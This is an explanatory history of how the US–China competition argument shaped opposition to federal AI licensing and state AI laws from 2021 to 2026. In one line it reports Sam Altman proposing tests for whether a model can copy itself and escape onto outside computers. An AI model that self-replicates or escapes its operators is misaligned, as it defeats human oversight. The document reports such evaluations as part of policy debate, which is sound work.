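# How the US–China competition argument shaped opposition to federal AI licensing

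## Licensing proposals and the first appeals to China, 2021 to 2024

A licensing regime for artificial intelligence (AI) requires developers to get government permission before training or releasing certain AI models. The United States had no such requirement when the chatbot ChatGPT made the technology famous in late 2022, and Congress has not enacted one since. In 2023 several senators, researchers and company heads proposed one, mostly for frontier models, the most capable models at the time. They worried that these models could help people make biological weapons or manipulate voters on a large scale.

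Opponents made several replies, of which the race argument later became the most prominent. It claims that regulating American AI developers would help China overtake the United States. Its picture of a close contest with China owes much to a national-security commission that reported to Congress in 2021 and asked mainly for federal money and programs. Opponents began using that picture against AI permits in the spring of 2023, after permits had been proposed.

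### What a license would require

Under a licensing system, a developer has to wait for a government agency's permission before acting. The agency can attach conditions to that permission and can withdraw it. Advocates in 2023 repeatedly cited as American precedents the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses power plants, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews medicines before they go on sale.

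Other kinds of regulation involve less waiting, or none. Disclosure rules require a company to publish or report information. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) describes a House bill that would make the companies building the largest models reveal certain facts about how they train them, but would not require anyone to approve the models. Mandatory testing requires the developer to run specified tests or let outsiders run them, and it amounts to a license only if the developer needs an official pass before release. Under liability rules, a court can make a company pay for harm after it happens. Voluntary agreements, such as the safety promises that seven AI companies gave the White House in July 2023, carry no legal penalty of their own. Real proposals mix these approaches, and most licensing schemes make testing and disclosure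 conditions of the permit. The differences matter for the race argument because it is about speed. Publishing a document takes a large developer some staff time, whereas a permit requirement can keep a finished model off the market until the agency decides.

Opponents have used the race argument against both federal licensing and state AI laws, though the two are separate matters. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) compares the frontier-model laws of California and New York with a similar Illinois measure, which was awaiting the governor's signature in mid-2026, and finds that only the Illinois measure requires third-party audits. Opponents of a federal license usually complain of delay, while opponents of state laws usually complain of having to follow many different sets of rules at once and propose preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. The federal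 bill DLA Piper analyzes would preempt state rules "specifically regulating the development of" AI models. Someone could consistently want both preemption and a federal license, so opposition to state laws is weak evidence of a person's views on licensing.

### The proposals of 2023

On May 16, 2023, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023) is a rush record of the session. When Senator John Kennedy asked for specific reforms, Altman proposed a new agency that would license any effort "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the license away. He also wanted independent audits and safety standards that included tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether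 a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers.

Senator Jon Ossoff pressed Altman on which models the licensing regime would cover. Altman said the easiest threshold to set would be based on compute, the chips and computing capacity used to train a model, and that it could move as algorithms became more efficient. He thought a threshold based on capabilities would be harder to set but more accurate, and suggested that it might cover a model able to manipulate people's beliefs or help create novel biological agents. Open-source projects, small companies and individual researchers working below the threshold would face lighter rules. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was meant for capabilities that might emerge on the way to artificial general intelligence, rather than those models had in 2023. By that account, OpenAI's GPT-4 would probably not have needed a license.

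Marcus also favored a new agency. He wanted an FDA-style safety review before any system reached about a hundred million people, with power to recall products afterward. Montgomery asked for "precision regulation," meaning rules for particular uses of AI. She did not think a new agency was necessary, though she allowed that some tools might need a license.

China came up in the discussion of licensing mostly in exchanges with Altman. Senator Peter Welch, who had concluded that Congress needed an agency, asked what perils it would bring. Altman answered that regulators might "slow down American industry" so much that China or somebody else made faster progress. He still wanted an agency, but thought its design should guard against this. His Senate testimony two years later took a quite different position. Senator Lindsey Graham, another supporter of licenses, told Altman that Congress would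 never quite get the problem right without doing something about China. Altman replied that some controls with global effect would be needed. He had already suggested using American influence over the chip supply chain to get other countries to accept common standards.

The rivalry with China was used more as an argument against pausing AI development. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, rejected a "flat stop sign" because American adversaries were moving ahead, but said in the same remarks that he wanted safeguards. Marcus, who had signed the letter, thought the country needed research to keep pace with foreign rivals but that deployment on a massive scale could wait for review. Neither man treated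 competition with China as a reason to drop oversight.

Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, announced a framework for AI legislation on September 8, 2023 (Inside Privacy, *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*). The text from Blumenthal's office would have required companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition. To get a license, developers would have had to maintain programs for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and adverse incident reporting, and the body could have audited applicants. The framework was broader than Altman's proposal because it covered models already on the market and some models that were risky because of how they were used rather than how powerful they were.

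In May, Hawley had been unenthusiastic about an agency. He said that regulators usually end up controlled by the industries they oversee, and asked why Congress should not just let people sue. The framework includes both a licensing body, with conflict-of-interest rules for its staff, and a private right to sue. In its section on international competition, the senators proposed using sanctions and export controls (federal rules that ban sending listed goods, software or technology abroad, or require permission to do so) to limit transfers of advanced models and hardware to China and Russia.

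Not everyone in industry opposed licensing. The Center for AI Policy's *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* (2023) endorsed licenses for models like GPT-4 and quoted Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, calling the framework "a strong and positive step." CSET, a Georgetown University research center on security and emerging technology, noted that its executive director had told a House committee in June that a new body might be needed to license AI software. CSET cautioned that such a system would first need clear definitions.

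The framework did not become law. In April 2024, four other senators (two Republicans, a Democrat and an independent) proposed a narrower plan. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from Senator Jack Reed's office, sets out federal oversight of the hardware, development and deployment of only the largest future models, to guard against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. The sponsors said they wanted American companies to keep their advantage over foreign adversaries, and saw no conflict between that aim and having an agency oversee those companies.

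### Schmidt's commission and its successor

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence through a 2018 defense bill. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it. Members of Congress and the secretaries of defense and commerce chose the commissioners, according to The Washington Times (2021). The commission's final report, from March 2021, is the best single official source for the premises of the race argument. In the passage quoted in ASIS International's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation*, the commission called technological predominance the backbone of American economic and military power. It warned that China had the "might, talent, and ambition" to take the lead in AI within a decade if trends did not change.

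The remedies were mostly public investments and new government institutions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NSCAI Final Report Prioritizes U.S. Global Competition* (2021) lists up to $40 billion a year for AI research and development, a tuition-free academy to train digital specialists for public service, a new White House council on technology competitiveness, and a chip industry two generations ahead of China's.

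The commission made moderate recommendations on regulation. NSCAI's chapter *Upholding Democratic Values* covers privacy, civil liberties and civil rights in the use of AI for national security, so it mainly concerns the government's own systems. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the recommendations would require agencies such as the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security to produce risk and impact assessments, have third-party centers test national-security systems that could affect people in the United States, and give individuals ways to contest decisions. The firm thought Congress might later extend such tools to private companies. In *Caution ahead*, published in The Hill, some commissioners and members of the federal privacy oversight board also supported a temporary task force on AI's risks to constitutional freedoms.

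*AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards* (2021), from the privacy advocacy group EPIC, objected that the commission had proposed no substantive limits on AI use for Congress to enact. The criticism is fair, and it shows how far the commission was from proposing licenses. But the commission presented oversight as part of competing well with China, not as a handicap. Schmidt told Congress that the United States had to offer a "democratic model" of AI in the face of digital authoritarianism, and that citizens' trust would depend on assurance that government systems respected their rights.

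After the commission closed in 2021, Schmidt founded the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private nonprofit, to carry on its work. SCSP's main contribution on regulation in this period was a framework for identifying highly consequential uses of AI, which it published in 2023 with the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory. Under the framework, regulators in each sector would weigh the likely harms and benefits of particular uses and focus on those with the highest stakes. This resembles Montgomery's precision regulation much more than Altman's licensing agency, because it regulates the use of systems rather than the building of models. It is still a form of regulation, which is relevant context for SCSP's 2025 submission to the White House.

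Schmidt's remarks in 2023 were more skeptical of government. He told the Australian Financial Review in April that he opposed the six-month pause because it would simply benefit China. On NBC the next month, he argued for letting companies set reasonable boundaries first, based on government's lack of expertise rather than on China. He said that nobody in government yet knew enough to get the boundaries right, and that government could later build a regulatory structure around what industry had worked out.

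### The argument in steps

Put together, the race argument runs roughly like this:

1. Leadership in AI largely decides a country's economic and military power.
2. China is close enough behind the United States to take that lead.
3. Rules on American developers slow them down without slowing Chinese developers.
4. Therefore rules on American developers endanger American security.

The commission made the claims about power and China's position, but not the claim about rules. Altman made that claim conditionally when he warned Welch that a badly designed agency could slow American companies too much.

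The conclusion also depends on assumptions that its users seldom state. Law professor Abiri (2025), who attacks the argument in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, identifies and rejects three: that a technological lead lasts, that removing rules speeds developers up, and that the security gained from speed outweighs the security lost along with the safeguards. Even if all three hold, the argument's strength depends on how much a rule slows developers. A six-month pause delays them by six months, a license by however long the review takes, and a disclosure duty perhaps hardly at all. A person can therefore find the argument convincing against the pause and weak against the 2023 proposals.

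Altman's scheme would have used a threshold to exempt small companies and open-source researchers, which is a reasonable answer to worries about competition within the United States. But a threshold does little to address the worry about China, because any lead the United States has rests on the few large companies that the threshold would cover.

### What Leach found in the Senate hearings

Rachel Leach's *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) examines how this kind of reasoning appeared in all six "Oversight of AI" hearings that the Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, some 15 hours of testimony. Leach sorted the witnesses by affiliation, grouped passages by theme, and found three recurring shared understandings: that AI promises tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and what Leach calls "AI nationalism," the belief that American companies are doing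 necessary work by building technology that promotes the country's culture, values and interests. In Leach's reading, industry witnesses laid out these ideas and senators took them up, which had the effect of shutting out criticism.

The quotations under AI nationalism make different arguments. William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, spoke of balancing security and misuse concerns against "preserving the U.S. lead," which is close to the race argument. Rijul Gupta, head of the company DeepMedia, warned senators against copying China's state-driven style of regulation, an objection to a kind of government that would apply even if China were decades behind. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would carry the values of the Communist Party, a concern compatible with strict regulation or none. The paper omits Altman's warning to Welch, the plainest version of the race argument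 at the first hearing. Leach's theme is therefore good evidence that companies and senators both used patriotic language, but rather weak evidence of how often anyone argued that rules would hand the lead to China.

The method also has weaknesses. Leach was the only coder, the approach is openly interpretive, and the paper doesn't count how often each theme occurs, so readers cannot tell whether a quoted idea was common. Leach reports in the methods section that 21 people testified, but later writes that industry representatives made up "ten of sixteen participants." The appendix lists 21 witnesses. Eight are labeled only as technology industry, and three more share that label with academia or ethics research. That makes 11 of 21, a bare majority, although the abstract claims that participants "overwhelmingly" represented the industry. Leach also writes that neither Altman nor Blumenthal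 was willing to consider regulation that would slow AI development or limit the companies' power, though both had publicly asked for licenses that an agency could refuse.

### Objections that do not depend on China

Much of the early opposition to licensing would have existed without any foreign rival. Within days of the May 2023 hearing, the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity published *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI*, which starts from the cost of compliance. OpenAI was already established and had billions in support, so it could afford a licensing process, while a promising startup would have a reason to stay small enough to avoid one. On this view, the government would be helping to make the industry more concentrated.

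The group's other main worry was that an agency that grants licenses could pressure companies to do what officials prefer. The article asks whether TUSK, a conservative search engine, would ever get a license for its chatbot. It also argues that existing law already applied to AI, citing a joint statement in which the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and two other agencies promised to enforce that law against AI companies. The article says licensing would harm innovation and competition and let China close the gap with the United States, but its arguments about incumbents, censorship and existing law do not rely on the point about China.

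Supporters of licensing shared some of these concerns. Marcus told Welch that an agency could keep out small players while changing little, and Altman agreed that the regulatory burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leaders. The conflict-of-interest rules in the Blumenthal–Hawley framework address the danger that industry captures its regulator, but not the fear that officials would use licenses to punish disfavored speech. Addressing that fear would require limits on the grounds for refusing a license.

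Some senators also doubted the government's competence to regulate AI. Kennedy asked the witnesses to assume that many members of Congress did not understand AI and might damage it in their enthusiasm to regulate. Hirono said she could not picture a licensing scheme that could cover such a vast technology. Blumenthal, a former state attorney general, warned that Congress could create ten new agencies and the companies would still "run circles around 'em" unless the agencies had money and scientific expertise.

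## DeepSeek, the White House submissions and the drive against state laws, 2025

On January 20, 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released R1, a model that worked through problems step by step before answering, as OpenAI's o1 had done since September 2024. R1 was an open-weight model: DeepSeek published its trained parameters, so anyone could run or modify it. It came close to o1 on several mathematics and programming tests, and after its release it was hard to argue that Chinese developers were years behind American ones.

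News coverage focused on a training cost of about $5.6 million. The figure comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the model from which the company made R1, and estimates the cost of one training run. DeepSeek multiplied roughly 2.8 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. The estimate excludes earlier research and experiments, salaries, the purchase of the chips and the extra training that turned V3 into R1, so a company starting from nothing would have had to spend far more.

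Training models with less compute did create a problem for licensing that has little to do with the race with China. In 2023 Altman had thought that a threshold based on training compute would be the easiest to set. V3 took roughly 3 × 10^24 arithmetic operations to train, based on the model size and quantity of data that DeepSeek reported. That is about a thirtieth of the level at which President Biden's 2023 executive order required American developers to report to the government. A permit requirement set at the same level would have missed V3, and even a lower one would not have let an American agency stop a Chinese company from publishing the weights.

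### Who drew a conclusion about regulation

Nvidia's shares fell about 17 percent on January 27, erasing nearly $600 billion in market value, as traders worried that cheaper training would mean fewer chip sales. President Trump called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" for American industry that day and said cheaper methods could be a good thing.

The first proposals in Congress targeted China and did not change domestic AI rules. Hawley, who had proposed licensing with Blumenthal sixteen months earlier, introduced a bill to cut AI trade and research ties with China. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood sought to ban DeepSeek's app from government devices. The leaders of the House select committee on China asked for tighter export controls on chips.

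Those who saw the release of DeepSeek's R1 as a reason to deregulate were mainly in the White House and venture capital. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that R1 showed Trump had been right to revoke Biden's order, which Sacks said had hamstrung American companies while China did nothing similar to its own. In Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025), Matt Perault, head of AI policy at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), called the release a "Sputnik moment." Perault said the country could not have a national competitiveness strategy with "a state-by-state patchwork" of laws.

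R1 is good evidence that China was close behind, but not that American rules were the reason. No American developer had needed a license. Biden's order had mostly required reports from the largest developers, and American companies had still released models at least as good as R1 while the order was in force.

Vice President Vance made the administration's general case against regulation at a Paris summit on February 11. He warned that excessive rules could kill the industry as it was taking off, and that large incumbents might ask for safety rules to protect themselves, much as Americans for Prosperity had argued in 2023. Most of his case did not depend on foreign rivalry, which came up mainly when he urged other governments not to rely on technology from authoritarian regimes.

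### What companies asked the White House for

Trump ordered an AI Action Plan on January 23, 2025. On February 6, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) issued a request for information inviting public comment. NITRD, the federal office that helped run the consultation, published 10,068 responses (NITRD, 2025). According to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, tech platforms were using DeepSeek's success to push for controversial policies.

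OpenAI (2025) conceded that DeepSeek's R1 was "at best on par with several US models," but took it as evidence that the American lead was narrow and shrinking. The company listed state AI laws among China's strategic advantages, reasoning that states can enforce them more easily against domestic companies than against Chinese ones, so the burden falls only on American companies. This is a more specific version of the claim that rules slow American developers without slowing Chinese ones, and the point about enforcement is plausible. But OpenAI did not estimate the delay. It cited 781 AI-related bills introduced in the states that year, most of which could be expected to fail.

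OpenAI proposed that the Commerce Department run a voluntary partnership with developers, perhaps by "reimagining" the federal AI Safety Institute. Companies that joined would get help with security threats, easier routes to government contracts and protection from state rules on the security of frontier models. OpenAI cited California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed in 2024, as an example of such a rule. Participating companies would have faced no binding rules on frontier-model security from either the states or the federal partnership.

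Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025) made similar recommendations but named China only in a passage about patents. Google wanted voluntary government evaluations of major risks and federal preemption of state laws affecting frontier models. In a passage about foreign regulation, it said governments should generally not put "regulatory checkpoints" on model development. Fortune (2025) noted that Google could accept federal regulation of particular applications if developers were not held responsible for misuse.

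Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025) set out a16z's position in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*. They wrote that R1 had shown how neglecting competitiveness "may slow American AI development and allow other nations to catch up." R1 showed that another nation was catching up, but not that neglect in Washington had caused it. They argued more fully about small companies, some of which have no lawyer on staff and would struggle to comply with rules that a large rival could handle.

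| Submission | China | Federal approval of models | State laws | Export controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | DeepSeek as a sign of a shrinking lead | None proposed; "purely voluntary" partnership | Preempt rules on frontier-model security for companies that take part | Bar China from American systems; end limits on compute for friendly countries |
| Google | Named only on patents | Voluntary evaluations | Preempt laws affecting frontier models | "Balanced" controls; fewer burdens on American cloud companies |
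| Ramaswamy and colleagues (a16z) | R1 as a warning | Regulate harmful uses, not model development | Federal lead on models; states police harmful conduct | Not discussed in the firm's public summary |

Both OpenAI and Google wanted changes to the AI diffusion rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025 to limit exports of advanced chips to most countries. They feared that American companies would lose business in countries that were not adversaries. Trade groups had similar concerns. American Action Forum's *The Forthcoming Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* reports that a software industry association warned that heavy-handed controls might hurt American competitiveness more than they hurt adversaries, and that almost every party wanted the controls to be precise. Competition was therefore an argument for loosening export controls as well as domestic rules, although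 OpenAI still wanted China shut out.

Amazon and Meta were among the thousands of other commenters, according to PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*. The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest business lobby, began its letter by endorsing the aims of Trump's January order (*USCC AI Action Plan 31425*, 2025). SCSP, the private successor to Schmidt's commission, favored targeted oversight, in keeping with its 2023 framework for highly consequential uses. In the same consultation, Anthropic and several safety groups asked for more government involvement.

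### Altman before Cruz's committee

On May 8, 2025, Altman testified in the Senate again, this time before the Commerce Committee, alongside Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the cloud company CoreWeave, and Brad Smith of Microsoft. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025) is the official record of the hearing.

Ted Cruz, the chairman, began from the premise that "America has to beat China in the AI race," but most of his evidence concerned Europe. He said that the American and European economies had been about the same size in 1993 and that the American one was now more than 50 percent larger, and he credited technology and the shale boom. The shale boom has no bearing on AI rules. The rest of the comparison may support the claim that heavy regulation slows technology companies, but Cruz did not say how much it slows them or whether the delay would let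 China catch up.

He also wanted Congress to copy the internet policy of the 1990s, including what he called a ten-year moratorium on internet taxes. The 1998 law set a three-year moratorium, which Congress later extended. It restricted taxes, not safety or consumer rules.

After criticizing SB 1047 as a California "DMV for AI model registration," Cruz asked Altman how harmful it would be "to winning the race for AI" if America followed the EU and created "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI." Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." He said that American companies needed computing infrastructure, research and data, and that people would turn to foreign products if rules held American ones back.

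Cruz worded the question as if the approval process would be heavy-handed, and he attributed such a process to Europe. The EU's AI Act does not make developers of general-purpose models wait for approval, though it imposes documentation duties and requires testing and incident reporting for the most powerful models. SB 1047 would have required safety plans and audits, but not a permit. Cruz also told the witnesses that the bill had been "overwhelmingly defeated," although the California legislature had passed it and the governor had vetoed it.

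Tech Policy Press's *Sam Altman Testifies at US Senate Hearing on AI Competitiveness* describes Altman as rejecting proposals for developers "to vet their systems before rolling them out." This description is broader than Cruz's question, which was about government approval, not testing.

Even on the narrow reading, Altman had changed his position considerably. In 2023 he had volunteered the idea of a licensing agency and treated a slowdown relative to China as a risk to manage in its design. This time he had a chance to distinguish a heavy-handed license from a sensible one and did not. He still didn't oppose all rules. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no. He said that "some policy is good," but that he had become "more afraid that it could go too far." Schatz had just said he knew of nobody on the Democratic side proposing European-style preapproval.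 By this point, the policy Cruz was arguing against had few visible sponsors on the committee.

Smith, Microsoft's president, had welcomed the Blumenthal–Hawley framework, including its licenses, in 2023. Now he agreed with Altman and warned that preapproval requirements, "including at state levels," would really slow innovation. Congress had changed too. Axios' *AI leaders make their hands off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025) found that its tone had shifted dramatically toward little or no regulation since Altman's earlier appearance.

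The clearest figures on delay at the hearing concerned data center permits, not AI law. Smith said that Microsoft could usually get state and local permits in six to nine months, while a federal wetlands permit often took 18 to 24 months. He thought the biggest factor in the race would be whose technology the rest of the world adopted. If the aim is to move faster than China, this testimony is a better argument for permitting reform than for removing AI rules, though Congress could do both.

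OpenAI continued to support voluntary review. In September 2026, Altman called the administration's voluntary review of a forthcoming model a "productive process" (Axios, *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026).

### Why the state-law moratorium failed

Within days of the hearing, House Republicans put the state-law moratorium into the year's large tax and spending bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decisions. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, defended the moratorium before a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee on May 21, arguing that a flood of state bills would fragment the national market and weaken the country against China. He said Congress should pause state rules while it worked out a national policy. The House passed the bill the next day by one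 vote.

In the Senate, Cruz took charge of the provision. Republicans were using budget reconciliation, which lets a bill pass with a simple majority but confines it to budgetary matters, so he rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. On July 1, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

Cruz himself voted for removal once he had lost, so the vote doesn't show that 99 senators had rejected the race argument. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, made the decisive break when she withdrew her support for a compromise she had negotiated with Cruz. It cut the ban to five years and was meant to spare laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which protects musicians and others from unauthorized AI imitations. Blackburn decided that the exemptions were too weak and said Congress should pass its own protections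 before blocking the states'.

That objection points to the proposal's main weakness. The moratorium would have removed state protections without adding federal ones, and the reconciliation procedure made it very hard to add any. Attorneys general from 40 states and territories opposed it, as did 17 Republican governors. For many of these Republicans, the question was whether Washington should override their states at all, and the argument that China was close behind did not address that.

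The China argument also fit the moratorium badly, because concern about China is mainly about frontier models, while the moratorium also covered state laws on deepfakes, automated hiring decisions and chatbots for children. A senator could believe that the country needed the best models and still see no strategic value in blocking a law against fake recordings of singers. Hawley, who was among the toughest members of Congress on China, opposed the moratorium. Its backers might have done better with a narrow ban on state rules for developing frontier models, which is close to what OpenAI and Google had requested in March. Such a ban would probably still have drawn the complaint that federal rules were missing.

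### From the Action Plan to the December order

Trump published the Action Plan, titled *Winning the Race*, on July 23. It contained no licensing regime. It told agencies to steer AI-related funding away from states with burdensome AI rules, but said that Washington should not interfere with prudent state laws. It gave the Commerce Department's renamed AI institute a role in evaluating frontier models for national-security risks in cooperation with developers, an arrangement similar to the partnership OpenAI had proposed. It also called for stronger enforcement of export controls on chips, so the administration was treating competition with China as a reason to restrict some companies' sales while it removed other rules.

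By November Republican leaders were again trying to block enforcement of state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*), likely through the annual defense bill. On November 26 members of Congress wrote to party leaders of both chambers that they strongly opposed putting a "sweeping moratorium" in that bill (Office of Rep. Matsui, 2025). Nearly 300 state lawmakers signed a separate letter written by a South Carolina Republican, according to The Daily Upside's *Silicon Valley's Most Prestigious VC Pitches AI Regulatory Ideas to Congress*, and Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said he would go ahead with AI protections in his state. Congress left the moratorium out of the bill.

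Trump turned to executive power instead, signing an order on December 11, 2025, that again presented AI as a race with foreign adversaries. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states that kept them. It also called for a legislative proposal to preempt state AI laws nationwide but leave child-safety laws in place, a concession to the objections that had defeated the moratorium.

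An order of this kind can pressure states, but it cannot repeal their laws. OpenAI had acknowledged in a footnote to its March submission that preemption of state laws "will require an act of Congress." A company covered by a state law still has to comply until a court strikes the law down or Congress overrides it.

### Preemption in 2026

The White House asked Congress for preemption again in its National AI Policy Framework. Senators Chris Murphy and Schatz responded by introducing the GUARDRAILS Act, which would repeal the December order (Office of Sen. Chris Murphy's *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump’s State AI Law Moratorium*).

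Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made a more serious attempt at a bargain. Their draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would have preempted state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)), but it was much narrower than the 2025 moratorium. States could not regulate the development of models, but The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* notes that they could still apply laws to models once they were in use. This would allow most rules on deepfakes or children's chatbots but put at risk the frontier-model laws of states such as California and New York.

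On June 16, more than 200 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to drop the preemption, as Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported. They warned that a freeze would keep them from acting while AI was advancing quickly. Supporters of preemption drew the opposite lesson from the technology's speed, because they feared that state rules would slow American companies.

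Obernolte and Trahan spent seven weeks revising the draft and introduced part of it on July 23 as the FRONTIER Act. According to the sponsors' summary, carried by Capitol Releases, the bill has narrower preemption and would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report serious incidents to a new Commerce Department official. The summary mentions no permit. In 2025 OpenAI had offered voluntary cooperation in return for relief from state law, whereas the 2026 bill would make developers accept mandatory duties in exchange for it.

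In early December 2026 Congress still had not enacted general preemption of state AI laws. The FRONTIER Act was pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September (LegiScan, 2026) and will expire in January unless Congress passes it first. Democrats won both chambers in November. Axios had expected that, if they took the House, their own framework would be a likelier basis for federal legislation than Trahan's deal. Written after the election, Smith's *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will survive the midterms, though the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

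## The reply that rivalry with China calls for oversight

Some of the people most worried about losing to China wanted more federal oversight of AI. Their case took shape in early 2025. They accepted the race argument's premise of rivalry with China but attributed the American lead to other causes: chips that China could not buy, laboratories that Chinese spies could not easily steal from, and a government that knew what the newest models could do. Most of them asked for testing, disclosure or security standards, and few wanted the government to have the power to block releases.

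### Amodei on chips

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* in January 2025 that DeepSeek's success made controls on chips more important. He was answering people who thought it proved the controls had failed. He guessed that better methods were cutting the cost of training a model of any given quality by about three quarters each year. Companies put the savings into better models and spent as much as before, or more, so greater efficiency did not reduce their demand for chips.

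Amodei used that trend to judge DeepSeek's V3, which he thought came close to American models seven to ten months older. A year of normal progress would cut the cost of training such a model to about a quarter. V3 was also somewhat weaker than the American models, so he halved that figure. By his estimate, it would have been ordinary for V3 to cost one-eighth as much to train as they did.

Amodei also thought smuggling could supply only a limited number of chips. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth roughly $1 billion, and some had probably entered China illegally. He argued that smugglers might hide trade on that scale but would struggle to hide $100 billion of it. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. He concluded that only well-enforced controls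 could keep China from getting them.

None of this concerns the testing or licensing of American models, so a reader could accept all of it and still oppose regulating American developers. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the controls, since they hamper its Chinese competitors and it has no chip sales to lose.

### What Anthropic and the safety groups asked for

Anthropic argued for oversight in its March response to the OSTP request for information (Anthropic, 2025). It asked the government to acquire the staff, secure computers and methods to test any powerful model, foreign or domestic, for national-security risks. One of its main examples was the Chinese model R1, which in Anthropic's own tests answered most questions about making biological weapons, even when the questioner's intent was plainly malicious. Anthropic did not think R1 was capable enough to be a direct danger.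 It said developers "should be required" to test for critical risks if evidence emerged that AI systems posed them. Testing would thus become mandatory only after the government had found such evidence, and Anthropic did not ask for an agency that could block a model's release.

Anthropic connected laboratory security to the chip controls. A thief who copies a model's weights gets the benefit of the chips used to train it, which China could not legally buy. The company wanted the controls to cover the H20, which Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. It also wanted to lower the limit on orders that buyers in many countries could place without review, which was then 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about $40 million. In *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, its response to the plan Trump published in July, Anthropic called strict export controls and transparency standards crucial next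 steps.

Jones (2025), in *Anthropic looks to chip and energy strength to secure American AI dominance*, pointed out that a testing rule would change little for Anthropic, which had already let the American and British governments test Claude 3.5 Sonnet. OpenAI had agreed to similar tests. This is some evidence that testing need not slow the leading companies much, though it is also easy for a company to recommend a rule that would barely affect it.

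In its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025), the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research nonprofit, estimated that China was about six months behind the United States in AI, and blamed weak early chip controls for the narrow gap. It expected tighter controls to affect the use of models sooner than their development. AI companies were already using an estimated 60 to 80 percent of their compute to run models, so a Chinese company short of chips would have to choose between serving customers and doing research. The institute also wanted federal standards for protecting model weights from state hackers, and a government center to evaluate models with developers' voluntary cooperation.

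Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, wanted the government to attach conditions to its contracts with AI developers. To hold federal contracts, developers of state-of-the-art models would have to show strong safeguards against weapons of mass destruction. To hold defense contracts, they would have to let intelligence agencies try to break into their systems. A company could avoid both conditions by forgoing government contracts. The group also wanted a voluntary channel for reporting AI incidents.

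### Licenses for chips, and a bill that could stop a release

Schmidt, whose commission had made much of the official case that the contest with China was close, also rejected the argument that this contest ruled out mandatory testing. In 2023 he had wanted companies to set the boundaries first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a "hands-off" strategy whose supporters oppose any requirement on AI companies, even tests for weapons capabilities, in case it lets China win. The paper calls this "neither a credible nor a coherent strategy" for national security. But the strategy it describes also includes selling chips to adversaries and publishing the most advanced model weights, and few people held all of those views; OpenAI, for example, wanted to keep China out.

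Hendrycks and colleagues propose licensing sales of high-end AI chips. A seller would apply for a license that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfers, and sellers with good records could earn exemptions if they reported every resale. Inspectors would check that the chips stayed at their declared locations, and the chips could report their own locations. For AI models, they instead rely mostly on incentives for companies to build in safeguards against misuse.

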